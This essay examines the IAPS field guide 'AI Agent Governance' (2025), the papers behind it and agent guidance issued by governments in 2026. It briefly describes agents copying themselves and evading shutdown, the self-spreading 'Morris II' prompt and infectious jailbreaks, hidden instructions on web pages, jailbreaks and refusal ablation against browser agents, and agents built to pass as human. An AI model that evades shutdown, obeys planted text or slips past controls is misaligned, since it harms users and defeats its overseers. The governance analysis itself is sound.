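# "AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide" (IAPS, 2025) and the governance of AI agents

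## Why AI agents came to be treated as a separate problem, 2023 to April 2025

An AI agent is an AI system that can pursue goals in the world on its own, with little or no instruction about how to do so. For example, an agent can choose a flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay, where a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. Agent governance is the technical, legal and policy work of managing the risks of such systems and spreading their benefits. The term is recent, and most of the ideas behind it come from a handful of papers that appeared between early 2023 and early 2025. *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide published in April 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gathers those ideas and argues that agents need their own field of governance.

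### What makes a system an agent

Computer scientists have built agents for decades, mostly for narrow settings such as chess. The current kind dates from 2023, when the open-source projects AutoGPT and BabyAGI connected a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, to software that let it carry out plans as well as suggest them. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how these systems work. The model chooses what to do next. Software called scaffolding writes the model's prompts, converts its output into commands for a browser or a code interpreter, and passes the result back to the model for another round. A system told to produce a pitch deck and send it to five suitable investors repeats this loop until it has sent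 the deck or gets stuck.

The remaining parts of the design are tools and memory. Tools are programs and online services that the model can call, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system. Short-term memory is the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. To keep information longer, the scaffolding stores it in an outside database and retrieves it when a task needs it.

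Errors compound in a loop like this. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At the CSET workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

No agreed test separates agents from other software, so most writers describe systems as more or less agentic. According to IAPS, a more agentic system can handle more complex goals and environments, including long-range goals that nobody has spelled out in detail. It also acts on the world directly, instead of only giving a person information to act on, and adapts to circumstances its makers did not foresee. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) contrasts image generators, which are less agentic, with language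 models that have enough tools to plan and book a holiday. The CSET workshop used hacking as an example. A chatbot that suggests code to a human intruder is less agentic than a system that wins a staged hacking contest, and a system that carries out a real intrusion from a single instruction is more agentic than either.

### The forerunners

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues asked researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability to prepare for systems that are given a goal but not told how to reach it. They expected slow, diffuse harms and a loss of people's collective power to decide how to run their communities. They also insisted that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from the humans who build and use it.

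*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published the same year by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, addresses how to divide responsibility for agents. In its running example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. The paper proposes an initial set of seven baseline practices covering every party, and a rule that at least one person or legal entity must answer for each uncompensated direct harm. It also announced OpenAI research grants of $10,000 to $100,000.

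The CSET report of October 2024 added a survey of technical safeguards and of the areas of law that already apply. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) then treated the subject as a principal-agent problem, a concept long used by economists and lawyers. Such a problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another whom it cannot fully observe or direct. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, imagines telling an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The agent will have information that its user lacks (information asymmetry), and it must interpret how much discretion the instruction allows (authority). It may not serve the user's interests (loyalty), and it may pass parts of the job to other agents, which raises the same questions.

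These works agree on a good deal, but they are less independent than they appear. Kolt and Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who had also co-written the OpenAI paper, both contributed to the CSET report. The IAPS guide acknowledges comments from O'Keefe and Alan Chan. Agreement within such a small group is weak evidence that outsiders would have divided the subject in the same way.

### The IAPS field guide

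Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz released the guide on 17 April 2025, and a version followed on the preprint server arXiv in May. They drew on a literature review and interviews with experts, and ran no experiments. They start by observing that companies were investing heavily in agents, while only a few researchers, mostly in civil society organisations, public institutes and the leading AI companies, were working on how to govern them. IAPS considered society "largely unprepared".

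"AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide" opens with two invented futures. In the "agent-driven renaissance", companion agents help elderly people with medication and appointments, almost everyone has access to an agent, and only agents with a known ID may trade on financial platforms. In "agents run amok", a cluster of forgotten agents keeps thousands of shell companies alive and buys up abandoned strip malls, other agents hold hospitals to ransom, and neither deployers nor the police can reliably shut any of them down. The Field Guide does not treat either future as the most likely. It uses them to argue that the outcome depends partly on policy measures that someone has to design beforehand.

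The guide bases its account of risk on affordances, the ways an agent has been given to affect the world. A model with access to a bank account can do harm that the same model could not do without it. In malicious use, the risk is that agents replace the skilled labour a crime requires. A chatbot can explain how to break into a network, but a capable agent could find the weakness, break in, maintain its access and copy the data for someone who understands none of those steps.

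Accidents range from ordinary malfunctions to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. "AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide" describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, organisations might gradually hand over decisions in areas such as regulatory compliance or finance. Their staff would lose the expertise to do the work, competition would make it hard to go back, and by the time the bad effects were clear, the systems would be too entrenched to remove. This could happen without any agent resisting control. In the second, agents obtain computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown, much as a computer worm builds a network of infected machines. The Field Guide acknowledges that some people find loss of control implausible, and that it seemed unlikely given the capabilities of the time.

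Security risks grow because every tool, interface and stored memory gives an attacker another way in. Someone who tampers with an agent's memory could pass as an authorised user, and an "infectious jailbreak" could spread from one compromised agent to others that exchange messages with it.

Some harms would appear only with mass adoption. Power could concentrate among the people who build and finance agents, and a government that used agents for surveillance and repression would need less public support to stay in office. Another possible harm is "hyperswitching" (Van Loo, 2019), in which AI assistants move millions of customers at once to a slightly cheaper provider. The firm they leave may face something like a bank run, even though each customer gains from the switch.

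All of this might still be ordinary AI governance with higher stakes. IAPS gives four reasons for thinking otherwise:

- Agents can do complicated things for users who never learn whether or how they did them, which sharpens Kolt's problems of information, authority and loyalty.
- They work through outside tools and services. These widen the damage an agent can do, but they also offer places to intervene: a bank can refuse a payment that the model's developer failed to prevent.
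- They interact with one another, and may collude, clash or pass on faults. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated the last of these with "Morris II", a malicious prompt that causes an AI email assistant to copy it into messages to other assistants.
- They could help to govern, for instance by monitoring other agents at a speed that no human inspector could match.

Agents' potential to help with governance is more an opportunity than a difference in risk, and it would require agents that people already have reason to trust.

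The guide closes with six open questions. How can anyone evaluate agents' performance and risks as the systems grow more autonomous? Which technical, legal and policy measures would keep agents safe and ensure that someone is accountable? How should societies distribute the benefits? How would widespread adoption affect politics and the economy? How must existing law and policy change? What role should agents themselves play in governance? The guide answers the question about measures at greatest length, sorting proposals into five kinds. Several of the other questions, such as how to share benefits or adapt the law, would fit equally well in a guide to AI governance in general, which is one reason to doubt that agents need a separate guide.

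### Does the subject need a field of its own?

Much of the case against treating agents as a separate problem comes from people who take agents very seriously. Toner and colleagues saw no sharp line between agents and other AI, and judged that the risks are in many cases extensions of familiar ones. Existing law also applies to agents. The US Federal Trade Commission has declared that there is no AI exemption from the rules on consumer protection or fair competition, and contract, tort and agency law will all have a role. Chan and colleagues called their own focus on agency a continuation of earlier work on automated decision-making. Even Kraprayoon and colleagues concede that the problems of product liability, though more severe for agents, remain "conceptually similar". One of their own examples of harm is Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A tribunal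 held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages without relying on any special law for chatbots.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a paper from the same month as the guide, worked out what reuse might look like in practice. (Gabriel had also contributed to the CSET report.) They point to three existing models: the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, the European Union's AI Act, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The car scale grades autonomy, and the other two match safeguards to the level of risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to change an environment that matters. Goal complexity covers how far a system can break an aim into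 parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Their grades for four real systems were these:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

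Agents with higher grades would get more oversight. An agent at autonomy level 1 might need only periodic review, while one at level 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for humans to override it. The middle rows matter most for the dispute because they compare a plain chatbot with a language model that can use tools. The two differ by one step on three of the scales and score the same on the fourth. That looks like a difference of degree, which a regulator with a graded scheme could handle without creating a new field.

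The scheme fits software agents poorly, though. Efficacy combines a system's causal power with its environment, which is ranked from simulated, through "mediated", where the system affects the world only through human beings, to physical. Each step up in power or environment adds a point, except that a system which can only observe scores 0 in every environment. An agent that moves money through a bank's interface uses no human intermediary and touches no physical object, so it is neither "mediated" nor physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude with tools mainly under "mediated", while noting that it can also act more directly. Yet purely digital actions can do serious harm, as CSET had pointed out with the example of cybercrime. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as initial guidance, and they too want existing frameworks to address what is new about agents. They stress, for example,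 that a system's profile changes when someone adds tools or memory to the same model. A safety judgement about the model alone may therefore no longer hold once a deployer adds them.

The best argument for treating AI agents as a separate problem is that existing ways of controlling and testing may not work on them. Kolt thinks the theory developed for human agents describes the problem well, but doubts its remedies. Employers manage human agents with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. Financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goal, supervision may fail when the agent works at superhuman speed and scale, and it is unclear how anyone would penalize software with fines or shame. Toner and colleagues consider tests of a standalone model insufficient, because what distinguishes an agent is what it does when it interacts with other systems. IAPS cites experimental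 evidence from 2024 that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may stop refusing them when it runs as an agent. If that result holds generally, a regulator who approves a model as a chatbot still knows little about how it will behave as an agent.

Kolt's point about penalties is weaker than his point about supervision, because courts can hold the company behind the software liable instead of punishing the software. The accountability rule in the OpenAI paper is meant for this purpose. The argument from interaction between agents also deserves somewhat less weight. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many failures among several agents closely resemble failures in agents that work alone, although the single-agent failures are also far from solved.

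Later writers have mostly favored special treatment for agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) systematically reviewed the literature and identified features of agents that they think warrant targeted attention. However, a review of papers on agent governance draws mainly on authors who already considered the subject distinct. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues more specifically that rules fixed at the design stage are not enough and that governance has to operate while an agent runs. It is a conceptual paper with no implementation or experiments.

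The two camps nearly agree on liability. Toner and colleagues suggest asking whether a new feature of agents is different in degree or in kind, since existing doctrine can probably stretch to cover differences of degree. They think the "state of mind" of an AI system may be a difference in kind, because negligence often depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. If courts decide that an agent has no mental state, its users and developers might escape liability that they ought to bear. IAPS emphasises a more mundane difficulty. When an agent makes hundreds of connected decisions over a long period, it is hard to separate the developer's design, the deployer's oversight and behaviour that nobody chose. A court can do this with existing concepts of fault, provided someone has built a way to record what the agent did, on whose instructions and with which tools.

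## The five kinds of measure in the report, April 2025

IAPS uses the term "agent intervention" for any measure that prevents, reduces or manages a risk from agents, and it sorts these measures by their intended outcome. Technical measures can act at three layers, a division taken from the CSET report by Toner and colleagues. The model layer is the language model that directs the agent. The system layer is the scaffolding and other components around the model, and the ecosystem layer is everything the agent interacts with, such as payment networks, websites and other agents. Laws and standards can support these measures, for instance by requiring every agent to carry an ID.

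| Kind | Intended outcome | Who would mostly carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent acts in line with the values, intentions and interests of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), and people have grounds to trust that it does | Developers, during training |
| Control | The agent stays within set limits, even if it is misaligned or an attacker has hijacked it | Deployers and the services the agent uses, sometimes users |
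| Visibility | People can observe and understand what the agent does and is capable of | Developers, deployers and service providers |
| Security and robustness | The agent withstands attacks and works reliably in adverse conditions | Developers and deployers |
| Societal integration | Agents fit into social, political and economic institutions, and someone is accountable for harm | Legislators, courts, standards bodies and industry |

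To compare the five kinds of measure, suppose a small firm tells an AI agent to buy twenty office chairs, for which its usual supplier charges $5,000. The agent finds an unfamiliar online seller offering the same chairs for $4,000 and pays by bank transfer. The seller is a fraud, and the chairs never arrive.

### Alignment

Companies align chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. IAPS expects this to work less well for agents, because a task with many steps is harder to judge than a single answer. A more capable agent might also learn to do what a safety check should prevent without triggering the check.

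IAPS cites two papers, one by Kumar and colleagues and one by Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, as evidence that refusal training weakens in agents. Two kinds of attack seemed to work better on agents that operate a browser than on the underlying models. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around the refusal. Refusal-vector ablation alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. These results matter when a fraudster wants an agent to run fake shops, but they have little bearing on an agent whose user only wants to buy chairs.

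For the honest user, a more relevant measure is to match the agent's attitude to risk to the user's own. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study funded by an OpenAI grant, start from expected utility, the standard measure of an uncertain choice:

EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ)

Here u is the value of action A if the world is in state Sᵢ, and p is the probability of that state. A coin toss that pays 10 or costs 1 has an expected utility of 4.5. So does a toss that pays 1,000,010 or costs 1,000,001, but few people would treat the two as equal. Most people are averse to risk in most situations, and an agent that simply maximises expected utility ignores this.

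The chair purchase shows the difference. Suppose that after a fraud the firm still has to buy from its usual supplier for $5,000, spending $9,000 in all. If p is the probability of fraud, buying from the cheap seller costs $4,000 + $5,000p on average, which is less than $5,000 whenever p is below 0.2. An agent that minimises average cost would therefore accept a 15 per cent chance of fraud. Many owners would not take that chance to save an average of $250.

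To calibrate the agent, a developer first has to decide whose attitude to risk should count. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which copies its user's attitude, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer fixes or keeps within narrow bounds. For a proxy, the developer gathers evidence about the user from questionnaires, past behaviour or choices between hypothetical gambles, then trains the model on this evidence or writes it into the prompt. The evidence may be poor, since people's choices between hypothetical gambles do not predict their actual choices and vary with how the gambles are presented. A proxy that faithfully copied a reckless user would also endanger other people and could expose the developer to legal liability.

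### Control

Control measures are a backup for when alignment fails. They matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a system that can spend money or operate machinery can do more damage. IAPS includes control protocols in this category. These are procedures that aim to let people deploy a model safely even if it is strategically deceptive.

The simplest control for the firm would be a payment limit. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that pauses a large transaction until the deployer confirms that the user approved it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. With a limit of $500, the owner would have seen the $4,000 payment before it went out. But the owner would also see many harmless payments. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people may ignore warnings that come too often.

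A time-out stops an agent after a set period or a set number of actions. It would not have prevented an isolated bad payment, but it could keep a malfunctioning agent from repeating the order all night. In an orderly shutdown, the agent takes on no new work and finishes or winds down essential tasks before stopping, because an abrupt halt in one component could cause failures in others that depend on it.

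IAPS illustrates shutdown with a fictional content moderator called Sentinel, which detects that it is flagging more posts even though user reports have not increased. It pauses its removals, continues to observe, and sends a summary to human moderators, who correct its settings. This works only if the agent can detect its own fault, which a hijacked agent may not do. IAPS wants control measures to stop even a rogue agent, which would require a switch that the agent does not operate. Someone might also have to stop any sub-agents it had created, and according to *Visibility into AI Agents*, there was no method for determining when an agent had created one.

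Rollback applies after the payment. Chan and colleagues compare it to the way banks void fraudulent transactions. Rollback requires a mechanism for reversing an action and an interface for requesting the reversal. The firm's owner would report the payment, the bank or another party would check the claim, and the bank would return the $4,000 if it could still recover the money.

Honest merchants may oppose such a system, since they cannot predict demand if buyers' agents keep cancelling orders. Chan and colleagues think governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh this drawback, as US federal law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Rollback cannot undo physical harm, and it could make developers and users careless, because someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. One remedy is to offer rollback as insurance, with users paying a premium and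 a share of each loss.

### Visibility

An agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. Visibility measures are meant to let people find out which agent acted, for whom and how.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the history of that plane. The ID refers to an instance, which is roughly one chat session or one running copy of an agent working for one user. The ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes. For a first version, the paper suggests three attributes: documentation of the underlying system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The deployer assigns the ID when the instance starts and sends it with the agent's requests. A service that receives the ID can accept the request, refuse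 it or restrict the agent.

An ID is useful only if the service can trust it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and digital signatures guard against forgery. Preventing the third attack requires a secure link between the ID and the agent's output, for which Chan and colleagues point to existing standards that record where digital content came from. A genuine ID can also contain outdated information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the published documentation.

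They recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and think services should remain open to agents without them. In one of their scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents that make scam calls, and investigators follow the linked IDs back to the person responsible. They concede that police could probably find the culprit by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

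In the chair case, the bank could use an ID to identify the agent that sent the $4,000, but the firm needs to know who received it. The seller's agent, if there was one, would need its own ID, and someone would have to link that ID to a real person or company. Chan and colleagues call this step identity binding in the paper on infrastructure. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when, for example, a victim takes legal action. Fraudsters would avoid such a system if they could, so it would help most where marketplaces or banks required it.

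Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its dealings with tools and other agents. According to *Visibility into AI Agents*, they can also cover the agent's reasoning, its use of memory and changes to the model itself. The deployer's log gives a better picture of the agent's overall behaviour, while a log kept by a tool provider, such as a payment service, shows more about that tool's effects. The firm's log might show the owner's instruction, the pages the agent read, the sellers it compared and the payment order. An investigator could then tell whether the agent had misjudged an ordinary risk or followed an instruction hidden on the seller's page.

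More detailed logs reveal more about the user. If agents take over much of what people do, a record of an agent's activity becomes close to a record of its user's life, which governments or deployers could abuse. The paper suggests matching the level of detail to the risk and giving investigators only the minimum they need. Business customers already ask for little or no logging. Google's "no-logging" option for its language models kept records for only 72 hours, so they would be gone by the time someone noticed a problem a week later. IAPS acknowledges the general conflict between visibility and privacy but proposes no rule for resolving it.

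### Security and robustness

Security and robustness measures protect the agent from outsiders, unlike control measures, which protect others from the agent. Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, any of which may contain text designed to hijack them. They also run for long periods, so they are more likely to meet situations unlike those in their training.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent runs with restricted permissions. The firm's agent could search for chairs inside the sandbox without direct access to the bank account. To pay, it would send a request to software outside the sandbox, which would check the recipient and amount against the firm's rules and either release the money or block it. IAPS also recommends sandboxes for testing, so a developer could test the agent with fake sellers before it handled real money. But a working purchasing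 agent still needs a way to pay new suppliers, and a fraudulent order that looks like any other could pass the check.

If hidden text had hijacked the agent, a rapid-response system might protect the next customer. After seeing a few attacks, developers would retrain the agent's input filter to block others of the same type.

Staged access addresses the danger that attackers could use an agent as a powerful tool. IAPS imagines "Zer0", an agent that finds previously unknown flaws in software. At first, only vetted experts from certified organisations may use it, to protect critical infrastructure. After a fixed period for writing and installing fixes, a wider group of security researchers gains access under strict agreements. The public eventually receives a version with some functions disabled. The head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws in time and attackers have no comparable tool.

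### Societal integration

A liability regime would determine who compensates the firm if the bank cannot recover the money. In a negligence claim against the developer or deployer, the main disputes would be over foreseeability and causation. A developer might argue that, although fraud by online sellers is well known, nobody could have foreseen the chain of decisions that led the agent to this one. Causation is difficult because several failures coincided. The developer built an agent that considered only average cost, the deployer set no payment limit, and the owner did not say which sellers were acceptable. Correcting any one of these failures might have prevented the payment.

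In IAPS's example, a fictional advertising agent places a financial company's advertisements on extremist websites. An investigation finds that the developer had not tested the agent adequately, and the developer has to pay. A court could treat inadequate testing as ordinary negligence, but it is less clear who should pay when the developer tested carefully and still missed the fault.

Law-following agents would be aligned to a specific set of laws, rather than to values chosen by their developers or users. The proposal includes both regulation requiring such agents and technical work to build them and verify that they comply. IAPS fears that agents will otherwise be loyal only to their users and treat the law as an obstacle. A law-following purchasing agent would not have protected the firm from the fraud, because a customer who pays a fraudster has broken no law. Preventing the fraud would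 have required the seller's agent to follow the law, and a criminal would look for an agent that did not.

Commitment devices, which help parties to keep their promises, would have been more useful. With escrow, a third party holds the $4,000 and releases it when the chairs arrive. Agents could arrange this through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when its conditions are met. Chan and colleagues note that such a program needs a reliable source of information about the physical world, so someone would still have to confirm the delivery. If the seller refused escrow, the agent would also have a reason to look elsewhere.

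Equitable access schemes would guarantee broad, perhaps universal, access to agents, so that a few owners do not take most of the gains. They relate only indirectly to the lost $4,000. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that stronger agents may persuade or exploit weaker ones, and that performance may increasingly depend on how much a user pays for computing power. A small firm with a cheap agent could then be an easier target.

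### How well the taxonomy works

IAPS presents its taxonomy as one possible way to sort measures and accepts that a single measure may serve several purposes. For example, it lists escrow under societal integration, but escrow would protect the firm much as a payment limit does, and IAPS counts payment limits as control measures. Chan and colleagues divide agent infrastructure into attribution, interaction and response, which groups escrow with human oversight (interaction) and rollback with incident reporting (response). Their division makes it clearer when a measure takes effect, while the IAPS taxonomy is broader because it also includes training and law.

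IAPS states that most of the measures are largely untested. It illustrates each kind with a fictional vignette in which the measure works as intended. The vignettes help explain the measures but cannot show how often they would fail or what they would cost. Some of the measures have already been used in other fields, such as banking, where payments can be voided.

The guide misreports an important detail of one of the few experimental results in this part. To show that individually aligned agents can still do harm together, IAPS reports that two self-driving cars with different rules "crashed in 77.5% of simulations". Hammond and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted the runs in which the cars' choices conflicted and blocked an ambulance's path. They did not measure crashes. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US rule of moving right for emergency vehicles, and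 another on an Indian rule of moving left. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described simulated scenes in which an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, and the two copies then chose actions such as "move to right lane". They failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

The result supports the point that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together. It does not estimate accidents on real roads. The researchers gave the two models opposite rules, so frequent conflict was to be expected, and they say their simple experiment may not reflect cases with complex sensors or continuous steering.

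IAPS also does not rank the measures by cost or effect. Ranking them by effect would require knowing how often agents fail, and even in August 2026 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reported that there was often no consensus on how to estimate this for agents working alone. Chan and colleagues do not set priorities either, but it could help to use their distinction between oversight and rollback, which are useful even if few others adopt them, and IDs, which are useful only if other parties recognise them. By that reasoning, the firm should set a payment limit now, before spending money on IDs that its bank and suppliers cannot yet read.

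## Reception of the report and the guidance that followed, May 2025 to December 2026

The IAPS guide reached readers outside the small group behind it, including a law firm that treated its proposals as more settled than IAPS did. Governments published their own guidance in 2026, most of it about steps that organisations using agents could take themselves.

### How others used the guide

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, repeats the guide's judgement that agent governance is "in its infancy". It also cites the guide in observing that bonuses, monitoring and penalties assume actions that people can understand and decisions made at human speed, a point Kolt had already made.

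The ITU then discusses a "safe harbour", citing *Visibility into AI Agents*, under which deployers who log and disclose their agents' activity would face less liability. IAPS does not propose this policy in the guide, and says only that a liability regime is more feasible alongside technical transparency measures. The ITU suggests tying this protection, or reduced fines, to compliance with visibility standards, and points to precedents in cybersecurity and health data law. Such a rule would give deployers a reason to keep logs, but it could also protect a company that carefully recorded a harm and did nothing to prevent it.

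The ITU also borrowed the "agent-net" from the guide's optimistic fictional scenario. It is a layer of systems over today's internet through which agents use services and people supervise the agents. The ITU uses the idea to explain infrastructure that researchers have proposed. The ITU also wants workers, civil-society groups and governments in the Global South to help decide what agents log, who may see the data and when agents may operate. IAPS's own proposals on equality mostly concern access to agents and their benefits.

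The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *AI Governance in the Agent Era* that the five kinds of measure represent many of the "current best practices". That is true of some, such as sandboxes and access controls, which are ordinary computer security. But it overstates how established agent IDs and rollback are, since IAPS called its measures largely untested. Baker Botts also misstated the proposal on liability. IAPS wanted rules that divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, whereas Baker Botts suggested giving the agents themselves "internal liability regimes".

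In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, listed the guide as reputable guidance on single agents in its report for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The ITU, Baker Botts and the Gradient Institute all used the guide as an overview of the subject. None of them tested its five kinds of measure, so their approval is not evidence that the measures work.

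### The official guidance of 2026

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that deploy agents. It released version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. This ranges from a person reviewing and approving every action to the agent working without approval, though someone may audit it afterwards. In between, a person approves significant steps, or only critical ones such as deleting a database.

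IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make humans accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare the people who will use the agents. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the measures include giving an agent only the tools and data it needs and tying its identity to a supervising agent or user.

IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reviewers may come to trust the agent too much, a problem known as automation bias. In version 1.5 of its framework, IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves 500 payments in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not checking them. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore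 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), appeared on 1 May. The Directorate produced it with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, two American agencies, and the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand, according to the Canadian Centre's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. *Careful adoption* sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

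These agencies are more cautious than IMDA. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly limit their privileges, with continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. An agent that can send $4,000 to an unfamiliar chair seller would be hard to reconcile with that advice. Like the Singaporean framework, the guidance creates no new legal duties. In July the directorate recommended the guidance again in separate advice on agents in cyber defence, which also suggests logging what agents do and keeping a way to halt them.

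In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The initiative imposed no rules at its launch. NIST set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions, which can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid.

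The table sets the main contents of the three efforts against the five kinds of measure.

| Kind | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | CAISI initiative at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Tests of accuracy and adherence to policy | Behaviour is one of the five risk groups | Not among the pillars |
| Control | Limits on tools; human approval of critical steps | Low-risk tasks; strict privileges; human oversight | Not among the pillars |
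| Visibility | Agent identities; logs; monitoring | Identity management; continuous monitoring | Research on identity |
| Security and robustness | Access controls; guardrails; threat modelling | The main subject of the guidance | Research on security |
| Societal integration | Division of responsibilities; training for users | Accountability is one of the five risk groups | Technical standards, but no pillar on liability or access |

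The guidance covers societal integration least fully. IMDA addresses responsibilities within an organisation and between it and its suppliers. It also warns that staff may lose skills when agents take over their work, and IAPS raised a similar concern in its account of gradual loss of control. But IMDA's framework has no chapter on liability law, equal access to agents or inequality, and the cyber agencies' summary of their advice doesn't mention these topics either.

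Alignment also gets limited attention. A deployer's tests may reveal that an agent misreads its instructions, but the developer usually has to correct the underlying model. Both gaps probably reflect the intended readers, who are companies and public bodies that use agents. They can restrict permissions and keep logs, but most do not train language models, and the companies cannot write liability law.

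The overlap in the other rows does not show that governments followed IAPS, because restricting privileges and keeping logs are much older than AI agents. The cyber agencies want organisations to fit agents into their existing security frameworks. IMDA calls the risks "familiar", though it adds that they can appear in different ways through an agent's planning or tools. Officials evidently thought agents deserved separate documents, but those documents mostly adapt existing practice.

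### What developers disclose

To follow this guidance, an organisation needs to know how the available agents behave. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 198 of the 1,350 entries, or about 15 per cent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Most of the gaps concerned safety and how agents interact with their surroundings.

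The researchers considered 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing for 23, Free Malaysia Today reported in *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). They were much more willing to publish what their agents could do, an imbalance Staufer called "a weaker form of safety washing".

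These figures measure what developers disclose, so a developer that tested an agent thoroughly but published nothing would look as bad as one that never tested. The data also predate all three official documents, so they cannot show whether the guidance worked, though they provide a baseline for judging it later.

Almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The laboratories behind those models publish safety information with new releases, but many of the agents that other companies build on them have none. Published tests of a model are a poor substitute if, as IAPS feared, it refuses less reliably once it has a browser and a task. Reliance on the same models could make some measures easier, since an improvement in three model families would reach most of the market, but a flaw in one of them would spread just as widely.

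The AI Agent Index also found no established standards for how agents should behave on the web. Some agents are designed to bypass anti-bot protections and imitate human browsing. Voluntary agent IDs will do little to identify agents whose developers want them to pass as human.

Payment companies were already making it easier for agents to spend money. The ITU described a Stripe toolkit that lets a language model create a one-time virtual card or start a bank transfer with a single command. It also described pilots that would connect shopping agents to Visa's network. Analysts still saw no interoperable proofs of identity and no agreed way to decide who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

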